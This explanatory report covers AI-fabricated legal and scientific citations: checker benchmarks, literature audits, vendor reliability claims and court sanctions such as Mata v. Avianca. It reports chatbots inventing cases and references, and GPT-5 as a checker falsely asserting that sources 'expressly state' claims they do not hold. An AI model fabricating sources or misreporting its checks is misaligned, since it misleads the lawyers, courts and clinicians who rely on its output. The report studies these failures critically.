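GPT-5 had the best recall. It found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when it had no search tools. Its F1 score was 55.0%. Precision, here the share of flags that were right, follows from these two figures:

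precision = (F1 × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 41%

This matches the reported 40.8%. Each flag marks a piece of text, such as a case number or a quotation, and counts as correct if it overlaps closely enough with a planted error. So about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, but this does not mean that it flagged six in ten sound citations.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
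|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases caught | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched names and numbers caught | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| Misrepresented holdings caught | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Wrong page numbers caught | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| All errors caught (recall) | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

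The perfect scores on nonexistent cases came from an unrealistically easy test, because the researchers made these citations by naming series of law reports that do not exist. A chatbot usually names a real series and gets the numbers wrong. The second row is closer to what chatbots produce, and GPT-5 did just as well on it.

#### False alarms in a mostly sound brief

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. A careful lawyer's brief has far fewer. A citation checker would have lower precision on such a brief because it would catch fewer real errors while wrongly flagging about as many correct citations.

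The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms each tool would raise. The full set has 1,107 faulty citations and 3,392 sound ones. At its recall and precision, GPT-5 would raise about 0.4 false alarms per sound citation. In a brief with 50 citations, one of them wrong, it would raise about 20 false alarms and probably find the error. Claude Code would raise about three, but it would miss the error more than a third of the time. The estimate assumes that the 390 test texts resemble the whole set and that false alarms rise in proportion to the number of sound citations.

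Checking 20 false alarms might still be worthwhile before an important filing. But on routine work, a lawyer who has dismissed 15 in a row may well dismiss the next one without looking.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes. The agents found more than ten errors that the original lawyers had made, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a volume number of 587 that should have been 567. The researchers corrected the answer key.

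#### Paywalls and step limits

Court opinions in the United States are public, but no single free service holds them all. About 10% of the distinct citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. The test texts included 132 sound citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 33. Claude Code flagged only 14 because it searched for the case by its content instead of its number, but this method does not check the number.

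Page numbers are an even bigger problem because many exist only in the commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also lacks information on whether a decision is still good law, so it cannot support the last step of the check.

The official federal records system charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a search. People without a lawyer are the least able to pay and among the most likely to draft with a chatbot. In Canada, where a free public database covers all courts, a tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

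Checking citations is slow even for software. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per text, or between four and five per citation, and reached its step limit on 29.5% of the texts. Reaching the limit caused more than a third of its misses. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations, which would take GPT-5 more than 4,000 steps at the same rate.

### When the source is real and on topic

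*Is this Citation on Point?* tested only the comparison of a claim with its cited source. It gave 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models the text of the cited page or case, so paywalls and missing page numbers could not affect the result.

The models detected a swapped case 93% to 100% of the time when the replacement was unrelated and 74% to 93% of the time when it came from the same court opinion. When only the page changed, they detected the error 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% of the time in briefs. The same-opinion result is probably the most relevant to research tools, because a search that returns the wrong source usually returns one on a related subject.

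Models that raised fewer false alarms missed more errors. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4% of sound citations but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but flagged 35% of sound citations. Stricter instructions to check the page itself raised GPT-5's catch rate from 56% to 69% and its false alarm rate from 12% to 17%. Some of the test's labels are debatable, since legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with them only 84% to 88% of the time.

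An ordinary text search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. Of the wrong-page citations it accepted that included a quotation, 92% quoted words that appeared nowhere on the page. A sensible checker would use exact matching for quotations and a language model for paraphrases.

### Checking scientific and medical references

Scientific references should be easier to check than legal ones, because free indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex cover millions of papers. But a real work can be missing from an index, or the software can garble a reference before looking it up.

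Errors in citation-checking software can badly distort an audit. In January 2026, the first version of an audit of 50 survey papers on language models reported that 17.0% of their citations led nowhere. İlter (2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*) withdrew that figure in November after re-reading the reference lists from the papers' source files. The original software had extracted text from PDFs and damaged many of the identifiers. None of the 939 citations it had flagged as phantoms was fabricated. The new audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%), nine of them in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing.

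İlter had to review 326 doubtful references to find those 13. Most of the others were real papers, and many were blog posts, reports or theses. Nineteen were genuine works that the indexes did not include. Two of the fabrications carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. One gave the correct identifier for Self-Refine, a well-known paper, but changed its title and invented the author list, so checking only the identifier would not have exposed it.

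Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, which could be a wrong detail or an invented work.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
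| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the checker with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, and it missed nearly half of the bad ones. The test is small, but a much larger one, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), found the same trade-off. It used machine-learning references to test a simple DOI lookup and 12 language models without search. False alarm rates ranged from 4% to 70%.

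If 2% of references are fabricated, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of the 20 fabrications in 1,000 references and wrongly flag about 158 sound references. Gemini 2.5 Pro would wrongly flag only 49 but catch nine or ten fabrications. At İlter's fabrication rate of 0.14%, with the same false-alarm rates, Claude would raise about 125 false alarms for each fabrication it found and Gemini about 75.

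#### Why search tools can make false alarms worse

With access to three databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the bad references, up from 84% without them, but it also flagged 48% of the sound ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database is missing papers that the others have. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases agree that it is absent or when its details conflict with a record. Their checker works this way and passes the uncertain cases to a language model. It caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 4% of the sound ones, but they developed it alongside the test and treat the result as an upper limit.

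Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented. This would matter in a medical citation checker because doctors often need the newest studies.

Software can test web links directly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) estimated that 3% to 13% of the links from ten AI systems had never existed, based on links that were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. In a separate set of expert questions, medicine had one of the highest rates of failed links. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of the medical links failed, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

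When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. Another 10% to 20% remained uncertain because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. The tool confirms only that a page exists, so it does not detect misgrounded citations.

### What gets past authors, reviewers and editors

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and three servers for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Software searched for each reference's title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Because typing errors and gaps in the indexes had always left some titles unmatched, the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

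By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data stop in August, so they projected the remaining months. The projection is reasonable, since the August figures total 12,738, or about 153,000 a year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined one paper in ten.

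#### Two audits of the same archive

The audit in *The Lancet*, which found 4,046 fabricated references, also used PubMed Central, but with a stricter method. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the researchers looked up each reference by its DOI or PubMed number and compared that record with the details in the paper. If the two didn't match, they searched for the title in four databases and counted the reference as fabricated only if none had it. They put the system's precision at 91%. Practical Neurology points out that they did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

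The two audits give very different rates. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao's 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, while the *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit left out about 29 million references, including those with no identifier to check, and an invented reference may well have none. Zhao's method could overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise its estimate. The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and Zhao's as a plausible but much less certain total. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024.

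In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is a concern because guideline writers rely on reviews. One 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery had 18 invented references out of 30. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, other papers already cite some of the nonexistent works, and some appear in systematic reviews.

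#### Why reviewers miss them

Peer reviewers seldom look up references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, after three to five experts had read each paper. In biology, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. They also estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.

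Editors make the same mistakes. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial by a higher education journal's editors whose 31 references included at least nine that did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

Government reports can have even less outside review. The Trump administration's 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health contained fake citations, which officials played down, according to a *Science* article that Zhao and colleagues cite.

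Invented references may also make citations harder to check. Once a paper cites a nonexistent work, Google Scholar can create an entry for it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. A title that appears in several reference lists can look real to anyone who only searches for it. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so it would miss some invented references.

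### Penalties for authors

Conferences have responded faster than journals. ICLR (2026), another AI conference, treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. It ran an automated checker on its submissions and rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference. The checker produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. Authors could also appeal.

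The 2026 conference of ACL, an association for language-technology research, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. It had rejected other submissions for the same reason during review. ArXiv plans to ban researchers who use hallucinated references, according to a *Nature* article cited by Badalova and Mayr.

Medical journals had acted on almost none of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit. The audit recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review, screen what they have already published, and correct or retract papers whose conclusions depend on invented sources. Limiting corrections and retractions to those papers is sensible, because one false reference in the introduction of a clinical trial doesn't affect the results, while a review article with 18 false references out of 30 has little left to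 rely on.

Heavy penalties also need an agreed definition of hallucination, because an author should not face a ban for citing a real paper under the wrong conference. Some checkers count that error as a hallucination and others treat it as a slip, and Kim and colleagues found that this choice changes which checker ranks first.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Software looks up a reference quickly. *CheckIfExist* (2026), which describes one of the five free checkers, reports results within seconds, and most models in *HALLMARK* took one to ten seconds per reference. The human work afterwards takes much longer, but neither paper timed it, and *Is this Citation on Point?* did not measure the cost of a whole legal check.

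*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that papers often have 30 to over 100 citations and that its software leaves about five to ten to check by hand. If each manual check takes five minutes, a list of 60 references takes five hours without the software and 25 to 50 minutes with it. These times cover only checking whether the works exist.

Looking up all 20 citations in a brief takes 20 minutes and reading the cases takes five hours, at the one minute per lookup and 15 minutes per case assumed earlier. A lawyer can shorten this by reading only the cases the argument depends on. In two collections of legal texts, about 70% of the citations directly supported a legal rule, and the rest gave background or recorded a case's history. If the same share applied to this brief, the lawyer would read 14 cases, which would take three and a half hours.

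Whether those hours cancel the benefit depends on how the lawyer worked before. Someone who researches by hand already reads each case before citing it, so that reading adds no work, and the tool can still save time on searching and drafting. The added work is dismissing false alarms and replacing citations that fail the check. If most of the apparent time saving came from not reading the cases, a proper check will cancel it.

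#### Trusting the link or the checker

The doctors' ratings of OpenEvidence suggested that people often trust a citation because it looks checkable. At NeurIPS, 29 of the 100 fabricated citations included an identifier that belonged to another work, so a hurried reader would see a link to click. This evidence is indirect, since neither study measured how often readers accepted a claim because of its link.

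An AI checker can add to the false confidence. GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there in roughly two thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted. For the page about Atlantic City casinos, it made up a sentence on judging misrepresentations in context. A lawyer who read only that explanation would trust the citation more than before the check. Showing the page next to the claim would let the lawyer see the problem in a few seconds.

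## How vendors support their claims of reliability

Few buyers can recheck every answer a research tool gives, so they rely partly on the vendor's claims about its reliability. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compared archived copies of legal vendors' websites with the current versions. It found that most vendors had overclaimed and later backed down, sometimes by quietly editing a page. vLex, for instance, once promised that its Vincent AI tool referred to "only real cases and materials" and later adopted the motto "trust but verify". The comparison found little evidence that Harvey, another early company in the field, had ever promised output free of hallucinations. It covered only written marketing, so it missed anything sales staff promised in person.

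### "Hallucination-free" citations

In October 2023, LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI with a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The next spring, Wellen called these citations "100% hallucination-free" in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, a post on the company's website, but added that the company did not promise perfection.

The evidence a vendor needs to support a claim of reliability depends on how it defines a hallucination. LexisNexis' *Legal AI Citation Integrity* defines it as a citation, case or fact that an AI system has made up. By that definition, the company has to show only that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. By their broader definition, which also covers citations to sources that don't support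 the claim, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about one question in six.

Even the narrow claim, which covered only linked citations, may have been too strong. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, but they do not say whether those citations had links.

LexisNexis has since removed the phrase from the post. The edited version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024), calls the linked citations "verified and reliable". An ordinary reader may take this as a bigger promise than the original phrase, because "reliable" suggests that the source supports the answer. The citation check described in the post confirms only that the cases are real.

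In May, LexisNexis (2026) used narrower and clearer wording when it announced Shepard's Verify, a feature that confirms a cited authority "exists and is retrievable". LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) noted that this check apparently does not cover whether the authority supports the point it is cited for.

In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that Deep Research Verify, part of its CoCounsel Legal assistant, checks whether cited authority supports specific legal assertions. The announcement does not report how many unsupported citations the feature catches or how many sound ones it wrongly flags, and the company would need to show both to support its claim.

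At least one US lawyer trusted the older slogan. According to LLRX, the lawyer quoted the LexisNexis post to justify relying on Lexis+ AI and was later fined $3,500.

### Hallucinations reduced "to nearly zero"

Magesh and colleagues quote a February 2024 interview in which a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Showing that a rate is near zero takes a large sample. If 1% of a tool's answers contained a hallucination, 300 answers would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A vendor would need about 300 answers without a hallucination to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

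The result also depends on what counts as a hallucination. In the same interview, an executive appeared to use the term only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. A company press release from December 2023 used it for plausible answers that are "completely false", which leaves out partly false ones. The claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations could therefore be true even though the company's own tests found about one answer in ten inaccurate.

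In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, a post for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) recommended the broader term "errors" because customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question as about invented ones. By then, customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions. If one in ten answers were inaccurate, that would be about 150,000 inaccurate answers.

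Dahn thought most of these errors carried little risk because a lawyer who reads the cited law will usually notice them. That is reasonable for lawyers who do read it. Dahn also wrote that even at an error rate of 1%, every answer would still need checking, so even a true claim of "nearly zero" errors gives a lawyer no reason to skip the check.

### Answers drawn only from trusted content

Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, claimed that its controls required CoCounsel to answer only from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Supporting this claim would take a test like the one on Munin, in which researchers removed the source papers and counted how often the system still answered.

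LexisNexis has loosened its claim. In 2024, Wellen described answers grounded in a "closed universe" of LexisNexis content. The 2026 product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, also lists the customer's own documents and web sources, and calls the results "verified and traceable". The product, formerly called Lexis+ AI, has one mode that grounds every response in LexisNexis sources and another that offers general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a buyer needs separate error rates for the two modes.

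OpenEvidence has licensing deals with publishers such as *The New England Journal of Medicine* and Wiley. In their review *OpenEvidence*, Toronto librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) asked the tool for a detailed report on cervical screening guidelines in April 2026 and again in May. The first report had 13 references and the second 23, with more than four fifths in each coming from American sources. The librarians warn that answers often assume an American practitioner unless the user specifies otherwise. An answer based on a reputable source can therefore still give the wrong guideline for a patient in Canada.

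Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel under the trademark "Fiduciary-Grade AI". A fiduciary is legally required to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Thomson Reuters describes each principle behind the term as testable and "a design constraint, not a marketing claim". Outsiders can test whether every citation has a working link, but *The Weekly Inference*, a column from the law firm Steptoe, still tells lawyers to click each link and read the source.

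### Exam scores and user numbers

OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam in August 2025 and another on MedQA in September 2026. Multiple-choice exam questions supply the necessary facts and always include a correct answer, so a system never has to ask for missing details, cite a source or abstain. To use these scores as evidence of clinical reliability, the company would have to show that systems with higher scores also make fewer errors on doctors' open-ended questions.

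Adoption and productivity figures are even weaker evidence of accuracy. Thomson Reuters reports that one million professionals in 107 countries use CoCounsel. It also says that 91% of professionals agree CoCounsel helps them understand information better, and that the tool cuts the time needed to draft correspondence by 61%. LexisNexis advertises a 344% return over three years for large law firms, based on a study it commissioned from Forrester Consulting. In 2024, it advertised savings of up to 11 hours a week.

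These figures would be evidence of accuracy if users checked the answers and abandoned tools that made mistakes. They may not, judging by Thomson Reuters' reply to the Stanford audit, in which the company wrote that feedback before launch was "extraordinarily positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves". Customers can reasonably value a tool that makes mistakes, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of its error rate. A buyer should also ask whether the time savings account for the time spent checking answers.

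### The vendors' own tests

Internal tests are the most relevant evidence vendors offer, because they can use customers' real questions. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander rightly notes that a high score means little if the tasks do not resemble legal work, but outsiders can judge this only if they can see the tasks.

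Fifty tasks also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a tool succeeded on 45 of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

Buyers also need to know which product a result describes. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) examined a benchmark that compared Thomson Reuters' new model, Thomson, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thomson's first use in CoCounsel is Tabular Analysis, which answers questions about large sets of documents. Thomson Reuters built the wider assistant on Anthropic's software, so Thomson's score is not an error rate for legal research.

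Thomson Reuters' *From authority to insight*, an article on CoCounsel's research feature, claims that verification by attorney-editors "prevents fake citations". It describes specialists who grade the system's outputs against ideal answers. This grading can improve the system, but it cannot catch a fake citation in a customer's answer that no specialist has seen.

### Warnings and limits on testing

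Vendors' product warnings are much more cautious than their slogans. In 2023 Thomson Reuters advertised answers "grounded in good law", while warning users on the Westlaw tool's home page that it could produce inaccuracies and that they should do additional research. LexisNexis (2025) told customers that they must thoroughly vet every linked citation before using it in legal documents or advice. In May 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote that accountability "remains entirely human" however much of the work AI does. The company therefore uses "fiduciary-grade" to describe how it designs the product, while the professional using it still has the responsibility of a fiduciary.

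OpenEvidence makes users outside the United States responsible for complying with local law. Its chief executive has said that only physicians should use it, although people without an account can use a limited version.

Restrictions on access make the vendors' claims harder to check. LexisNexis bans automated queries, so anyone testing for an error rate below 0.1% would have to paste in about 3,000 questions by hand. Thomson Reuters sold the Westlaw tool to law firms but did not make it generally available for research.

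### Who stayed out of the Vals study

In the same reply to the Stanford audit, Thomson Reuters said there was "a clear need for third-party evaluation". It let Vals AI test CoCounsel for the February 2025 report, but LexisNexis withdrew from that report. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), neither company joined the October study of legal research or gave a reason.

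vLex agreed to take part but withdrew Vincent AI before publication, saying that Vals AI had not designed the benchmark for enterprise tools. There is something to this, because the study submitted single questions without follow-ups and so did not test the products' other features. But large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, helped to write the questions, and answering such questions is a basic job for a legal research tool.

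Artificial Lawyer also reports the complaint that products change between a test and its publication. The gap here was about three months, and it affected the companies that stayed in the test as much as those that withdrew.

Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage deserve credit for accepting publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the appendix to Vals AI's report includes the questions and answers, so outsiders can examine the test. Harvey published a hallucination benchmark in October 2024. A company's benchmark of its own product is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

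### Enforcement against accuracy claims

Regulators have acted against several AI companies over claims they considered unsupported. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, finalised orders in 2025 against DoNotPay, a consumer legal service, and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text.

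| Company | Claim | Alleged defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals | For five years, explain how it defines and calculates any advertised accuracy figure, or hire an independent auditor; warn customers of known harmful uses; no fine |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | The company had not tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's | Pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming to perform like a lawyer without evidence |
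| Workado | 98% accuracy | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text | Stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC |

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. By the earlier calculation, proving Pieces' figure would take about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. The word "severe" also needs a definition, because a narrow one could exclude most errors.

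According to the FTC, Workado developed its detector for academic writing but advertised it for much wider use. A vendor that tested its legal research tool only on well-known rules could similarly mislead buyers who use it for 50-state surveys.

None of these cases involved citations. Magesh and colleagues warn that vendors of legal research tools could also face claims under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets competitors sue over false advertising.

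### What a buyer should ask for

Some vendors offer advice on choosing a product. Thomson Reuters' *Buyer's guide* includes a framework for evaluating tools before deployment, but it also presents the company's own trademark, Fiduciary-Grade AI, as "the new standard for law". A buyer can learn more by asking every vendor for the same six facts. The last column of the table applies them to Thomson Reuters' 2024 claim of about 90% accuracy.

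| Fact | What to ask | Thomson Reuters' 2024 post |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Who chose them, and can we see them? | Not published in the post |
| Definition of error | Does it include misgrounded citations and outdated law? | Not given |
| Date and version | Which product, mode and model did you test, and when? | Tests before and after launch, with no version given |
| Coverage | What share of the questions did the tool answer? | Not given |
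| Selective risk | How many of those answers were wrong? | Impossible to calculate without coverage |
| Graders | Who graded the answers, and who employed them? | Lawyers; employer not given |

Readers need the missing coverage figure (the share of questions the tool answered) to calculate selective risk (the share of its answers that were wrong). A tool that gets 90 of 100 questions right has a selective risk of 10% if it answered them all, but about 2% if it declined eight and got two wrong.

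## Court sanctions and lawyers' duties

Vendors and American courts both leave the final check to the professional who uses the tool. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case in a filing is accountable for the citation, whichever tool produced it.

### From the filing to the penalty

Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, went through every stage of the process, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Wilson represented a security company that was suing the city. In April 2025 the city asked a federal court to dismiss the case, and Wilson filed a brief opposing the motion. About two weeks later the city told the court that four cases in the brief did not exist and that some of its quotations were not in the decisions cited.

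The court could not find the four cases either. It gave Wilson until September to supply copies or explain their absence, and Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At the hearing, Wilson offered three other cases with different courts, years or names. Wilson admitted to drafting the brief with AI and being unable to find the originals only when the judge asked questions. In October 2025 the court imposed a $7,500 penalty for frivolous conduct, which included misrepresenting seven other cases. It also required Wilson to send its order to the client and the local bar association.

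A federal judge can fine a lawyer or remove them from a case, but only the state can take away their licence. The bar association brought a disciplinary complaint, and the Ohio Supreme Court suspended Wilson indefinitely on 24 November 2026. The complaint covered five client matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so the suspension does not show that four invented cases alone would end a career. The Colorado case *People v. Crabill* (2023) is a better guide. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the lawyer in that case noticed the problem before a hearing, did not alert the judge and falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

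### The legal bases for sanctions

Federal courts can punish a false citation in several ways, and each requires a different state of mind.

| Legal basis | What it covers | State of mind required | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Papers filed in federal trial courts, except discovery papers | Failure to make a reasonable inquiry; some courts require more when the judge raises the issue | Whatever is enough to deter repetition, such as a fine or training |
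| Inherent power | Any abuse of the court's process | Bad faith, or conduct that amounts to it | Fine, legal fees, removal from the case, dismissal |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Lawyers who unreasonably prolong a case | From more than negligence to bad faith, depending on the appeals court | The extra costs and fees they caused |
| Rule 38, Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure | Frivolous appeals | None | The opponent's fees and up to double costs |
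| Professional conduct Rule 3.3, as adopted by states | False statements to a court | Knowledge | Professional discipline |

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support in existing law, or in a reasonable case for changing the law, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An invented case is not existing law, and because the test is objective, a lawyer who sincerely believed the case was real can still break the rule by not looking it up.

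An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge who raises the issue doesn't have to offer that chance, so some appeals courts set a higher standard in that situation. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires subjective bad faith, while the Eleventh, which covers Alabama, requires conduct "akin to contempt".

A court can find bad faith even when a lawyer did not lie deliberately. In *Mata v. Avianca*, as quoted by Legal Dive, the judge accepted that a careless check might only be unreasonable but held that signing without any check was bad faith. An Alabama judge found that a lawyer's extreme recklessness amounted to bad faith because the lawyer had ignored repeated warnings about AI. As such warnings become more common, lawyers will find it harder to claim an innocent mistake.

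Appeals courts also disagree about how much fault section 1927 requires. The Second Circuit requires bad faith, but the Sixth accepts something between negligence and bad faith. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers appealed a section 1927 sanction to the Sixth Circuit. Their brief cited a nonexistent version of *Jones v. Hamilton County* and stated that people without lawyers were exempt. In the real *Jones*, the court had upheld a sanction under the same statute.

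Rule 3.3 seems the weakest basis because it requires knowledge, and most of these lawyers say they did not know the cases were false. But New York's version also requires lawyers to correct a false statement of law they made earlier. An honest mistake can therefore become a knowing violation if an opponent points out that a case does not exist and the lawyer does not correct the citation.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

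In *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked it repeatedly for supporting cases.

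Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked the filing's style but had not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One supposed decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a widow's suit over a death and then became a man's claim that overbooking had made him miss a flight. It named three real judges, one of them from the wrong appeals court, and cited several other decisions that did not exist. Judge Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish".

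Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Judge Castel had threatened sanctions. By then he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. LoDuca had also obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to send letters to Mata and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. The firm disputed the finding of bad faith and said it had made "a good-faith mistake", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Judge Castel separately dismissed Mata's lawsuit because it was filed too late.

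### Who has to answer for a false citation

LoDuca's mistake was to trust a colleague of more than 25 years. Three lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow did much the same in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. They were defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's claim. Matthew Reeves, a partner, used ChatGPT to find support for two routine motions and added five bad citations without checking them. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, had checked Reeves's additions only for typing and grammar errors. William Lunsford, who led the group, verified nothing before he let Cranford add Lunsford's name.

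Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned all three lawyers, although only Reeves knew that AI was involved. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not sanction two other lawyers who were named on the motions but had not worked on them.

The motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so Rule 11 did not apply. Manasco thought this gap was unintended, but it meant she could sanction the lawyers only under the court's inherent power. To do that, she had to find something like bad faith for each lawyer separately.

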